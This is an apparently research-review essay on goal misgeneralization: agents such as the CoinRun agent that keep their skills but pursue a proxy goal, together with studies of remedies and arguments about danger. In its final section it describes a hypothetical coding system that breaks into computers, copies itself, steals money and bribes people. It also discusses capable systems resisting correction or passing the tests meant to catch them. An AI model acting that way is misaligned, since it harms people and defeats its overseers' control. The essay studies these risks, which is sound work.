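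Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argued that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability, though it is doubtful that they measure anything so broad. This is a position paper and doesn't study a sample. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how the field builds and uses datasets, warns that models can easily exploit accidental patterns in the data to "game" a task. Emily Denton and Alex Hanna worked on the dataset study, the position paper and the survey, so the three are not independent.

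The complaint is also old. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) argued that a popular archive of test data had drawn too much effort away from other problems and towards classification and regression (predicting a number). It quoted a journal editor who had objected in 1992 that researchers used the archive's datasets to calculate percent accuracy without regard to any larger task.

These studies show that benchmarks influence machine-learning research in general, but they don't show that benchmarks caused researchers to overlook goal misgeneralization, because none of them compared attention to the two kinds of failure. Birhane and colleagues sampled influential papers, many of which may have nothing to do with distribution shift, and their sample ends in 2019. Better evidence would be a case in which researchers noticed a wrong goal and left it out of their paper because reviewers wanted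 higher scores. In at least one case, the incentive to improve scores wasn't strong enough to keep goal misgeneralization out of a leading conference. Langosco and colleagues published their paper at ICML in 2022 without claiming a record on any benchmark.

### A coin that never moved

Incentives aside, benchmarks can also hide wrong goals when the test includes no situation where a wrong goal would make a difference. This was true of the original version of CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed at OpenAI and described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

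The game CoinRun was built to correct a flaw in how the field tested agents. Researchers usually tested agents in the same environments they had used for training, so an agent that had memorized its levels could score as well as one that had learned to play. CoinRun generates each level from a number called a seed, which makes it easy to produce as many new levels as needed and reserve some for testing.

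In every level, the figure starts at the far left, and the coin, the only source of reward, is at the far right. An episode ends when the figure gets the coin, dies, or has taken 1,000 steps. The length and height of the sections and the frequency of obstacles vary from level to level.

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on training sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times with fresh levels. The results below are for the better of the two network designs they tested in the full experiment.

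| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

These figures measure overfitting well. Agents trained on 100 levels solved almost all of them but failed a third of the new ones, and the gap nearly disappeared as the number of training levels grew. But an agent whose goal was to reach the coin and an equally skilled agent whose goal was to go right would have got the same score on every training and test level, so the 98.3% success rate is consistent with either goal.

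CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same distribution. It was not designed to test out-of-distribution generalization, and Langosco and colleagues had to change the levels to create a shift. Still, readers could easily have taken a high score on new levels as proof that an agent had learned to collect coins.

The 2018 paper also includes a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random over larger levels. Each coin earns 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9, so running to the right is a poor strategy. Cobbe and colleagues trained separate agents on this game and found that they overfitted too. Putting an agent trained on CoinRun into these levels would have been a rather messy test of its goal, because the new game also required exploration and memory. But the designers had already programmed a game that places coins at random, so moving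 CoinRun's single coin would not have been very difficult.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, added 15 other games and named the collection Procgen. CoinRun's coin stayed at the far right. To combine the games into one score, they rescaled the average reward *R* in each game and took the mean over all 16:

*R*norm = (*R* − *R*min) / (*R*max − *R*min)

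*R*max is roughly the highest score an agent can get. *R*min is the score of an agent trained with its observations masked, so it shows how well an agent can do without seeing the game. In CoinRun, *R*max is 10 and *R*min is 5. Since the reward for an episode is either 10 or 0, the masked agent must have reached the coin in about half of its episodes. An agent that reaches the coin in 90% of episodes has a normalized score of (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8.

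In hindsight, the blind agent's 5 points suggest that an agent could earn a good deal of reward by running and jumping to the right, without any notion of a coin. This would have been easy to miss at the time, because a blind agent also earned 4 points out of 10 in the hard version of Procgen's maze game, where the cheese lay in a random place. Some of those mazes are only 3 by 3 squares, which may explain the score. The formula also subtracts the blind agent's score as a baseline, and averaging over 16 games then hides how an agent failed in any one of them.

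Researchers went on to compete on this kind of score. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen contest at NeurIPS 2020, which its organizers believed was the first to focus directly on generalization across a broad set of generated tasks. They thought Procgen gave high-quality measurements because it combined performance from many different games. The combined score is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, but it doesn't show which goals the winning agents had learned.

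### Agents too weak to have the wrong goal

The other explanation is that agents need robust skills before they can misuse them. Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that must hold for goal misgeneralization to occur:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities.
2. Some proxy for the intended reward correlates with it much less, or even negatively, in the new setting. An agent that did well in training could only have been pursuing a goal that usually went along with the intended one.

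Even when both conditions hold, the agent may learn the intended goal and avoid the failure. That depends on which solutions the network and training algorithm favour. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler to recognize than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback, as the keys did in the keys-and-chests game.

Many game-playing agents of the 2010s did not meet the first condition. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported that agents trained on a fixed set of levels in two-dimensional arcade games overfitted heavily, and noted that popular benchmarks used similar setups. It called the study of overfitting and generalization in deep reinforcement learning "an important and neglected area in AI research". Generating new levels during training helped, but agents could then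 overfit to the kind of levels the generator produced. Something similar later happened in CoinRun, where agents could handle any new level but relied on something all the levels shared.

In an experiment with Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues made agents play levels in a fixed order and let them move on only after completing each one, roughly as in the Atari games that researchers had used for years. In most Procgen games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. It would make little sense to ask which goal such an agent pursues on an unfamiliar level.

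The agents in lava world had the same weakness because they too had trained on a single layout. It was reasonable for researchers in those years to concentrate on lost skills, since most of their agents' failures were of that kind.

The CoinRun results show when this changed. Agents trained on 100 levels failed a third of new levels with the coin in its usual place. If a researcher had moved the coin, roughly a third of episodes might still have ended with the agent dead or stuck, whatever its goal was. For agents trained on 16,000 levels, the figure would have been about 2%. These estimates assume that moving the coin doesn't affect how well an agent avoids obstacles.

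The agents trained on thousands of levels therefore met the first condition. They also met the second, because the coin was always on the right. Varying the things that an agent needs skill to deal with, while keeping the coin's position fixed, is likely to produce goal misgeneralization. Agents had met both conditions by December 2018 at the latest. Others may have met them earlier, since Langosco and colleagues consider the conditions easy to meet. They argue that almost every real-world problem requires varied training and that proxies are common in complex environments.

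Lack of skill is a much less convincing explanation in image classification. The networks that labeled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant dated from 2012 to 2015 and were already good at classifying ordinary photographs. Researchers could have tested which cues those networks followed several years before the CoinRun experiment was possible.

### Thirty hours on one processor

Weak agents are probably not the whole explanation. Capable agents existed by the time of CoinRun, but the first experiments demonstrating goal misgeneralization came at least two years later, in 2021.

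Computing requirements do not explain the gap. Langosco and colleagues used the same learning algorithm as CoinRun's designers and a closely related network, and their 30-hour runs were not unusual. In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a run of the same length, 200 million steps, took about 24 hours of GPU time, which they considered practical. They also offered an easier mode that needed about 3 hours.

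CoinRun's designers had spent far more on measuring overfitting. For each of two network designs, they trained nine agents five times over, at 256 million steps per agent. That is about 11.5 billion steps per design, or more than 50 times what a single agent needed in 2021. Anyone who still had one of the well-trained agents could even have skipped the training, moved the coin, and watched what the agent did. (The later experiments that varied how often the coin moved in training did require new agents.)

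Modifying the levels did not take much work either. CoinRun's code was public, and the main change was where the coin appeared. According to the paper, Jack Koch and Langosco independently had the idea of demonstrating the problem, and Lee Sharkey suggested Procgen and thought of the CoinRun experiment. Procgen gave them varied levels and a proven way to train a skilled agent.

This limits how much the difficulty of measurement can explain. Before agents could cope with new levels, a better measure would have found few competent failures in games like these. After December 2018, simple counts would have been enough to detect the failure in CoinRun. The lack of a standard measure may still be one reason nobody turned the problem into a benchmark, which needs a score that works for every entry.

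The delay after 2018 may be partly due to incentives, but it may also be due to the distinction circulating mainly on forums. Two or three years is also not very long for a new use of a benchmark to appear, and the gap is shorter if counted from the release of Procgen, which the 2021 experiments used. For reinforcement learning before 2018, the systems' lack of skill is the better explanation, because it explains why researchers saw so few competent failures. The studies of benchmark culture can't be tied to any particular experiment that researchers failed to run.

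Research after 2021 is a better test of incentives, because by then researchers had skilled agents, a published demonstration and public code for the modified levels. If scores held their attention, most later papers using Procgen should have kept reporting average reward on the standard levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) fits this prediction. It followed what it calls common practice, training agents on the first 200 levels of each game and evaluating them on the full distribution of standard levels. But this is one paper, and it studied a different question. Counting how many later Procgen papers tested their agents on levels with a moved coin or cheese would provide much stronger evidence.

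## Do methods for general robustness also correct wrong goals?

How much it matters that researchers focused on drops in accuracy depends on whether their methods also correct wrong goals. If a method that keeps a system working in unfamiliar conditions also keeps it pursuing the intended goal, then researchers were reducing goal misgeneralization without knowing it, and their neglect of the problem mattered little. Otherwise, the method may leave a wrong goal in place and make the system better at pursuing it.

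### Better plans for the wrong goal

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that better generalization can make a wrong goal worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, *p*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the current one and the agent's action. A reward model, *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*ₜ), predicts the reward for a situation. The agent generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results with the reward model, and acts on the best sequence. PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works roughly this way.

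Either the transition model or the reward model can fail under distribution shift while the other keeps working. A faulty transition model leads to a capability failure, and a faulty reward model leads to goal misgeneralization.

Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if the transition model gets any of them wrong. A model that is right about each step 90% of the time produces a working plan with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

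| | 90% right per step | 99% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward model: reaches the intended target | 35% | 90% |
| Biased reward model: reaches the wrong target | 35% | 90% |

A better transition model doesn't improve the agent's score if the wrong target is worthless, like the end of a CoinRun level without the coin, and lowers it if the target is harmful, like a wrong sphere in the cultural transmission game. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be ineffective or harmful when the goal is wrong. The sphere agent's memory was one such measure.

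The argument depends on holding the reward model fixed while the transition model improves, and few methods for robustness do that. More varied training data, for example, would normally change both models and might correct the bias. The argument also applies most directly to agents with separate models, which the CoinRun agent did not have. Ngo and colleagues extend the idea to single networks that may plan internally, but say it is an open question how much existing networks do this. Their position paper doesn't measure how often better planning worsens a wrong goal. It does establish that robustness can improve without the goal improving, so each method needs to be tested for whether it also corrects the goal.

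### Varying the right thing

The best evidence that robustness methods can also correct wrong goals comes from training on more varied data. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with different ranges of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the first 80%.

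More training data, however varied, corrects a wrong goal only if some of it separates the intended goal from the proxy. The original CoinRun levels varied in many ways but never in the coin's position, and the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained stopped relying on location only when the cheese appeared in a wide range of positions. Developers who vary the data by hand must therefore guess what the proxy is.

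Researchers on OOD generalization have developed a more systematic way of using varied data. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help a model find the true cause of its reward. The best-known version is invariant risk minimization, proposed by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. Developers collect training data from several environments and look for features that predict the right answer in the same way in all of them. The system learns a representation Φ, which turns each input into features, and a predictor *w*, which turns the features into an answer. Training aims to

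minimize Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* is the best predictor for Φ in every environment *e*

Here *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*. The condition on *w* excludes features whose meaning changes between environments.

Suppose a system has to predict whether an agent in CoinRun will receive a reward. The coin is at the end wall in 90% of one set of levels and 60% of another, so reaching the wall brings a reward at different rates, and no single prediction based on the wall is best in both sets. Touching the coin always brings a reward, so invariant risk minimization should favor the coin. But if the coin is at the end wall of every level in both sets, the wall and the coin are equally reliable, and the method gives no basis for preferring either. Langosco and colleagues offered invariant prediction as a possibility but did not test it in their experiments.

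### Searching for the worst level

Another approach is to look for levels on which the agent does badly compared with what was possible. The difference between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's own reward is called regret. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, whereas minimax-regret training tries to make the largest regret on any level as small as possible:

minimize over policies π: max over levels ℓ of [*V*\*(ℓ) − *V*π(ℓ)]

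*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes correcting wrong goals by training the policy to minimize its largest regret on any level. Regret on level ℓ is *V*\*(ℓ) − *V*π(ℓ), where *V*\*(ℓ) is the best expected reward on that level and *V*π(ℓ) is the expected reward the policy earns there. The proposal builds on earlier work in which a program searches for difficult training levels while the agent learns.

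To see why this might help, suppose reaching the coin is worth 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end and misses every moved coin earns 0.99 on average, while an agent that always gets the coin earns 1, so ordinary training only weakly favors the better agent. But the first agent's regret on a level with a moved coin is 1, the highest possible, so a program that searches for high-regret levels would keep presenting such levels until the agent learned to solve them.

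Unlike varying the data by hand, this doesn't require anyone to guess the proxy. It still requires a level generator that can move the coin and a reward that stays correct when the coin moves. If the generator always puts the coin at the end, the agent that runs to the end has no regret on any level, and the search does not detect the wrong goal. In practice, the program also has to estimate the best possible reward on levels that perhaps no agent has solved yet. The approach is therefore most promising where cases that separate the goal from the proxy exist but are rare.

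### A language model as reviewer

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested a remedy for cases where developers can't change the training environment. They used the maze game with cheese, placing the cheese at random within a region at the upper right corner. They stopped training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps, gave the language model GPT-4 Turbo 300 records of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the training might fail to produce the right goal. In 80% of their queries, the model's answer included the point that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

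They then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,800 pairs of these attempts and chose the better one in each. It chose the second attempt more often than the first (56% against 43%), so the researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes.

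With this reward model, agents earned more than ordinary agents in the test mazes at seven sizes of the training region and about the same at three others. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable in training. This makes sense because the new reward model could penalize going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but the agent resumed training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so the penalty could not correct its goal.

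The result shows that a system can help correct a goal without being good at the task, since GPT-4 Turbo could not solve the mazes itself. But this remedy is specific to goals. It requires someone, in this case a language model, to ask which goals the training failed to separate, and seeing a drop in accuracy doesn't lead people to ask that.

### Detecting an unfamiliar level

If developers can't prevent a system from learning a wrong goal, they might still limit the damage by making it ask for help in unfamiliar situations, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested in 2016. This requires OOD detection, which scores how far an input, or the network's response to it, departs from what was normal in training. Researchers have developed many methods for this, mostly for image classifiers.

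Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested several ways of deciding when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but with methods based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

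That would explain why the detectors failed. If the network responds identically to two screens that differ only in the coin's position, any score calculated from its response is also identical. The agent has no reason to be unsure either, because running to the right earned it a reward in thousands of training levels. A detector that examined the screen itself could register the moved coin, but the level would still contain only familiar objects. A level with altered contrast would look much stranger and would be more likely to cause a capability failure.

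The evidence on whether agents respond to the coin is somewhat mixed. The critic that Langosco and colleagues examined also showed no discernible response to it, but their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible. An agent may respond to the coin slightly in some situations, but too weakly for a detector to use.

The same research group reports that a simple rule outperforms the sophisticated detectors. Under this rule, the agent asks for help if it has spent a while on a level without solving it. This works in CoinRun because reaching the end wall without the coin doesn't end the episode, so a supervisor can still go back for the coin. An agent stuck behind a crate would also ask for help. Here a remedy for lost skills also works for wrong goals, because it depends only on lack of success.

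The rule takes time, and it would act too late if the wrong goal did damage immediately. In the group's experiments, the supervisor was also an agent trained on the test levels. The results therefore show what asking for help can achieve when a competent supervisor is available, but they provide less evidence about how to find one for tasks where nobody knows in advance what will change.

### Learning more than one rule

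A system could ask which of several rules it was meant to learn, instead of asking for help with the whole task. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method that learns several rules that fit the training data but disagree on unlabeled examples from the new conditions. Developers then use a little extra information, such as a few labels, to choose among them. For the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location, such a method might produce both a location rule and a shape rule. A single labeled star in the moons' usual place would be enough to choose between them.

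This approach tries to resolve underspecification after training rather than relying on training to produce the right rule. It suits goal misgeneralization well, since the system can keep its skills while developers choose the goal. However, one of the candidate rules must be the intended one, and the unlabeled examples must include cases where the rules give different answers.

*CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that also learns from new conditions without being told the right answers. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning on the test levels without reward information. *CoinRun* reports that it generalized to the correct goal. This test was easier than the one used by Langosco and colleagues, whose agents first encountered moved coins during the test itself. If the training rewards fit reaching the coin and reaching the end wall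 equally well, something in the algorithm must have favored the coin. The result doesn't show that the same preference would pick the intended goal in another game.

### What good performance in training can't rule out

All these methods depend on information that distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove what can happen without such information. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective *U* and another goal *Ũ* if exactly the same policies are best for both in every situation used for training. The two goals diverge substantially if, in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for *Ũ* does very badly by *U*.

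Their result concerns any training method that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between two substantially divergent goals, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one later. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that acts optimally for *Ũ* in every possible situation.
2. In training, the best policies for *Ũ* are also the best for *U*, so this agent performs optimally by the training objective.
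3. The method might produce any agent that does so, and therefore might produce this one.
4. In some situation outside training, the agent still acts optimally for *Ũ*, which means it does very badly by *U*.

More training in the same situations wouldn't help, because the agent with the wrong goal already has a perfect score in them. The agent is also fully competent everywhere, so the proof holds even when capabilities are perfectly robust. The proof is a stronger reason than the planner argument to think that skill alone doesn't correct goals, because it doesn't assume that the agent has separate models.

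The proof shows only that an agent may learn the wrong goal, not that it is likely to. Even this assumes that training could produce any of the successful agents, while real algorithms favor some over others. The failure also doesn't require exact ambiguity, since the maze agents relied on location even when the cheese wasn't always in the corner. But in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels removed both the ambiguity and most of the failures.

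Developers may not always have that option. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report honestly what they have learned, and one of its examples is a system that predicts whether computer code is correct. Human engineers provide the labels, and all the labels in training are right. The system might learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether an engineer would call it correct. To tell these goals apart by their results, developers would need code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice, which the engineers can't label reliably. In the coin game, by contrast, developers can create the missing examples by moving the coin. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use information from inside the network as well as its answers.

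### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

If real training algorithms favor some goals over others, researchers might be able to predict which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this in small mazes where an agent had to reach an object of a given color and shape. An agent trained only to reach red crosses could earn full reward by seeking red objects, crosses, or any object.

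The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents. They also trained agents with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. To find out what each agent had learned to pursue, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used every pair of 24 objects, including unfamiliar colours and shapes, for 276 test environments with 100 attempts in each.

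The agents' preferences were consistent, so the agents had kept more than their ability to move about. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. These predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This result does not show that anyone could have predicted an agent's preferences from its training.

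The researchers built a simple model of how training shapes preferences. It describes each agent with ten numbers, while the agent's own network has 4.8 million. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Each stage of training raises the value of the object the agent is rewarded for reaching, along with the values of similar objects. A table of similarities, fitted to the data and shared by all agents, determines how far the increase spreads.

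Suppose an agent trains on red crosses and then must choose between a blue cross and a red ring. If values start at zero for simplicity, the fitted similarities give the blue cross a value of about 0.90 and the red ring about 0.35. The value of reaching neither is fixed at 0. The model makes each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross about 50% of the time, the red ring 29% and neither 21%. These figures are calculated from the published model, not measured.

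Brown and Young tested the model on agents whose training histories they had held out. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction based on | Mismatch for held-out histories |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training | 0.207 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
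| All stages in order | 0.153 |

The last stage of training alone predicted the agents' choices much less well than the whole training history did, because preferences from earlier stages persisted. Further training may therefore fail to correct a goal, since an agent can learn a new target and still be attracted to the old one. The order of the stages affected the choices in some cases but explained little of the overall variation. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages, with a mismatch of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a baseline that gave each option an equal chance.

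On the data used to fit it, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of comparisons that weren't close to a tie. Its accuracy fell to 79.03% when the researchers left out attempts that reached neither object. Part of the model's success therefore came from predicting whether an agent would reach either object, which has more to do with capability than with goals.

In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line preferred colour to shape, so researchers can't assume that agents always prefer the same kind of feature. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, and they caution that the preference for shape may reflect the type of network.

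Their model also needed a list of the features an agent might pursue, which was easy to write for objects defined by colour and shape. It would not have predicted the CoinRun agent's goal unless someone had thought to include the end wall. For features on the list, though, the study shows that developers can use an agent's training history to learn something about its goal that they couldn't learn from its success in training.

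## Is competent pursuit of a wrong goal the more dangerous failure?

If a wrong goal did no more harm than a lost skill, it would matter little that researchers had recorded both as a drop in score. Most of the people who drew the distinction thought that a wrong goal was worse. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik called competent pursuit of the wrong objective the generally more dangerous failure, and compared the two failures to what Paul Christiano had called "malign" and "benign" ones. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described a learned system that competently pursues something unintended as a potentially dangerous robustness problem. Koch and colleagues, Shah and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues later made similar arguments. Between them, these writers rely on three premises:

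- An incompetent system does harm only by accident, whereas a capable one can bring about extremely bad outcomes.
- As systems improve, they lose their skills less often, but a wrong goal becomes more harmful.
- A capable system may resist correction or pass the tests meant to catch it.

### How bad can the outcome get?

Koch and colleagues wrote that an incompetent agent can at worst cause an accident, and gave the example of a self-driving car that fails to brake. They argued that an agent with the wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states".

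Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can be the more dangerous failure because some bad outcomes take skill to bring about. Suppose an agent reaches a disastrous state only by making ten particular choices in a row, each from four options. An agent that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), while a competent agent heading for that state gets there every time. The sphere agent scored below a random policy for the same reason.

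"Arbitrarily bad" is a stronger claim, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of it. In the paper's model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of their values, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*L), and the person's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each value. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, which the model expresses as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each value. The person gives a robot a proxy for *U* that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

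Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and quality. The figures below follow from those rules, an illustrative starting point and the assumption that no value can fall below zero.

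| | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers gain at first and then lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point by an attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility changes when the attribute uses slightly more of the limited resource:

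sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

Here the sensitivity equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources to revenue is worthwhile. When all four values are 5, the sensitivities are equal and utility is highest. The robot keeps shifting resources to revenue past this point because its proxy still rises.

The main theorem gives a condition under which every incomplete proxy eventually leads to a loss. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, and if a neglected attribute can fall low enough, the robot ends up at or below any level *u* that one cares to name. The proof runs as follows:

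1. Among the possible states with utility of at least *u*, take the one with the highest proxy score.
2. Lower a neglected attribute. This frees some resources and does not affect the proxy.
3. Spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, so the proxy score rises.
4. The new state beats the best state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. A robot that pushes the proxy to its maximum therefore ends up below *u* too.

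The condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can fully optimize at least one proxy, by some route, while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The second and third steps depend on the neglected attribute having room to fall. In the recommendation example it stops at zero, so the designers lose only about 2 points compared with the start. The paper opens with the story of King Midas, which illustrates what happens without such a floor. Suppose Midas divides 10 units of resources between gold and food, and his utility is ln(gold) + ln(food). An even split gives him about 3.2. A robot that counts only gold may leave him with 0.01 units of food, for a utility of −2.3, or with a millionth of a unit, for −11.5. The second outcome gives him only about a hundredth of a unit more gold than the first. His utility can fall without limit, but guaranteeing him one unit of food would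 keep it from falling below about 2.2.

The theorem concerns a form of reward misspecification in which designers leave the reward incomplete. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot got its objective, so it would also cover a misgeneralized goal of the same form. But many learned goals don't have that form. The theorem assumes a proxy that rises with things people value and an agent that maximizes it. The CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the end of a level, which uses up nothing people value and leaves the agent with nothing more to maximize once it arrives.

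### Harm from systems that don't work

One objection is that the severity of a failure may depend much more on the setting than on the type of failure. A maze agent with a terrible goal can only walk around a maze, while a self-driving car that fails to detect what is in front of it can kill someone.

Capability failures in cars have killed people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions two fatal crashes, in which an Uber self-driving car failed to detect a pedestrian and a Tesla failed to detect a truck. America's National Transportation Safety Board gave missing safeguards as probable causes, such as an alert when the driver's hands leave the wheel and remote monitoring of the vehicles' operators. Koch's example of a limited accident, a car that doesn't brake, can therefore be fatal. The power-grid agent in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which overloads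 the grid because it misreads demand, could do much more damage than a car without having a wrong goal.

Raji and colleagues selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology's failure had reportedly caused harm, using a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In Michigan, an algorithm wrongly flagged over 20,000 unemployment benefit cases as fraud, and one man it accused had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, most of them on grounds other than disproving the allegation.

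These cases show that systems can do serious damage without competently pursuing anything, but not which kind of failure causes more harm. Raji and colleagues chose cases because the technology had failed, and poor performance under changed conditions is only one of their many categories, which also include impossible tasks, bad data and false advertising. Some cases, such as the hospital systems that gave healthy patients priority over sick ones, may involve competent pursuit of a proxy.

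The paper also calls fears of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", because anyone who worries that AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. That was a reasonable point about many products on sale in 2022, but it is a weaker reason to postpone research on loss of control, which is meant to be ready before such agents are.

As the objection shows, a fair comparison of the two failures has to hold the setting fixed. On a busy road, one mistake can be fatal, so an incompetent driver and a competent driver with a bad goal can both cause a death. Where disaster requires a long series of correct steps, incompetence protects against it. The premise that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is more dangerous therefore holds in settings of the second kind, but not in much of ordinary safety engineering.

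Competence can also widen the setting in which a system acts. *Goal Misgeneralization* illustrates this with a hypothetical system that writes code and learns the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its work. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later the system learns enough about the world to find another way. It breaks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals money and bribes people to click. Its developers gave it only a programming job and internet access, but its skill let it reach much more that it could damage. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, but they know of no technical reason to rule out a catastrophe of this kind. The story answers the objection only for systems whose skills let them escape the limits people set.

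### Do better systems fail less safely?

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* expected capability failures to go away and alignment failures to get worse as systems get larger, which would make alignment failures the better target for research. Koch and colleagues similarly wrote that an agent with an incorrect objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

This is plausible if the wrong goal stays the same, and the argument about agents that plan with separate models describes how it could happen. But training a better system usually changes its goal as well as its skills. Koch and colleagues noted that when the true reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be less likely to adopt a proxy, because it can model the reward itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists larger models, more data and more computing power among possible remedies, and says that researchers still need to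 study how the problem changes with scale.

Ngo and colleagues replied that a very capable model may understand exactly what its developers wanted without adopting that goal, because the model doesn't choose its own goals. The training algorithm selects them based on how well they perform in training and on its bias toward certain solutions, such as simple ones, regardless of whether they are the goals people wanted.

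This reply shows only that scale doesn't guarantee the intended goal, not that scale makes things worse. Some of the evidence that Ngo and colleagues cite points the other way. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions mainly from English examples but also followed them in French, so a goal its developers wanted carried over to a new setting. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many misleading correlations. They argue that some would remain, because many real tasks require acquiring resources, so training could reinforce that as a goal.

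There is also some evidence that larger models can do worse. In experiments that Ngo and colleagues cite, small language models commonly ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger ones picked up the pattern and gave more false answers. Because the larger models erred by being better at following incorrect examples, the result is closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization.

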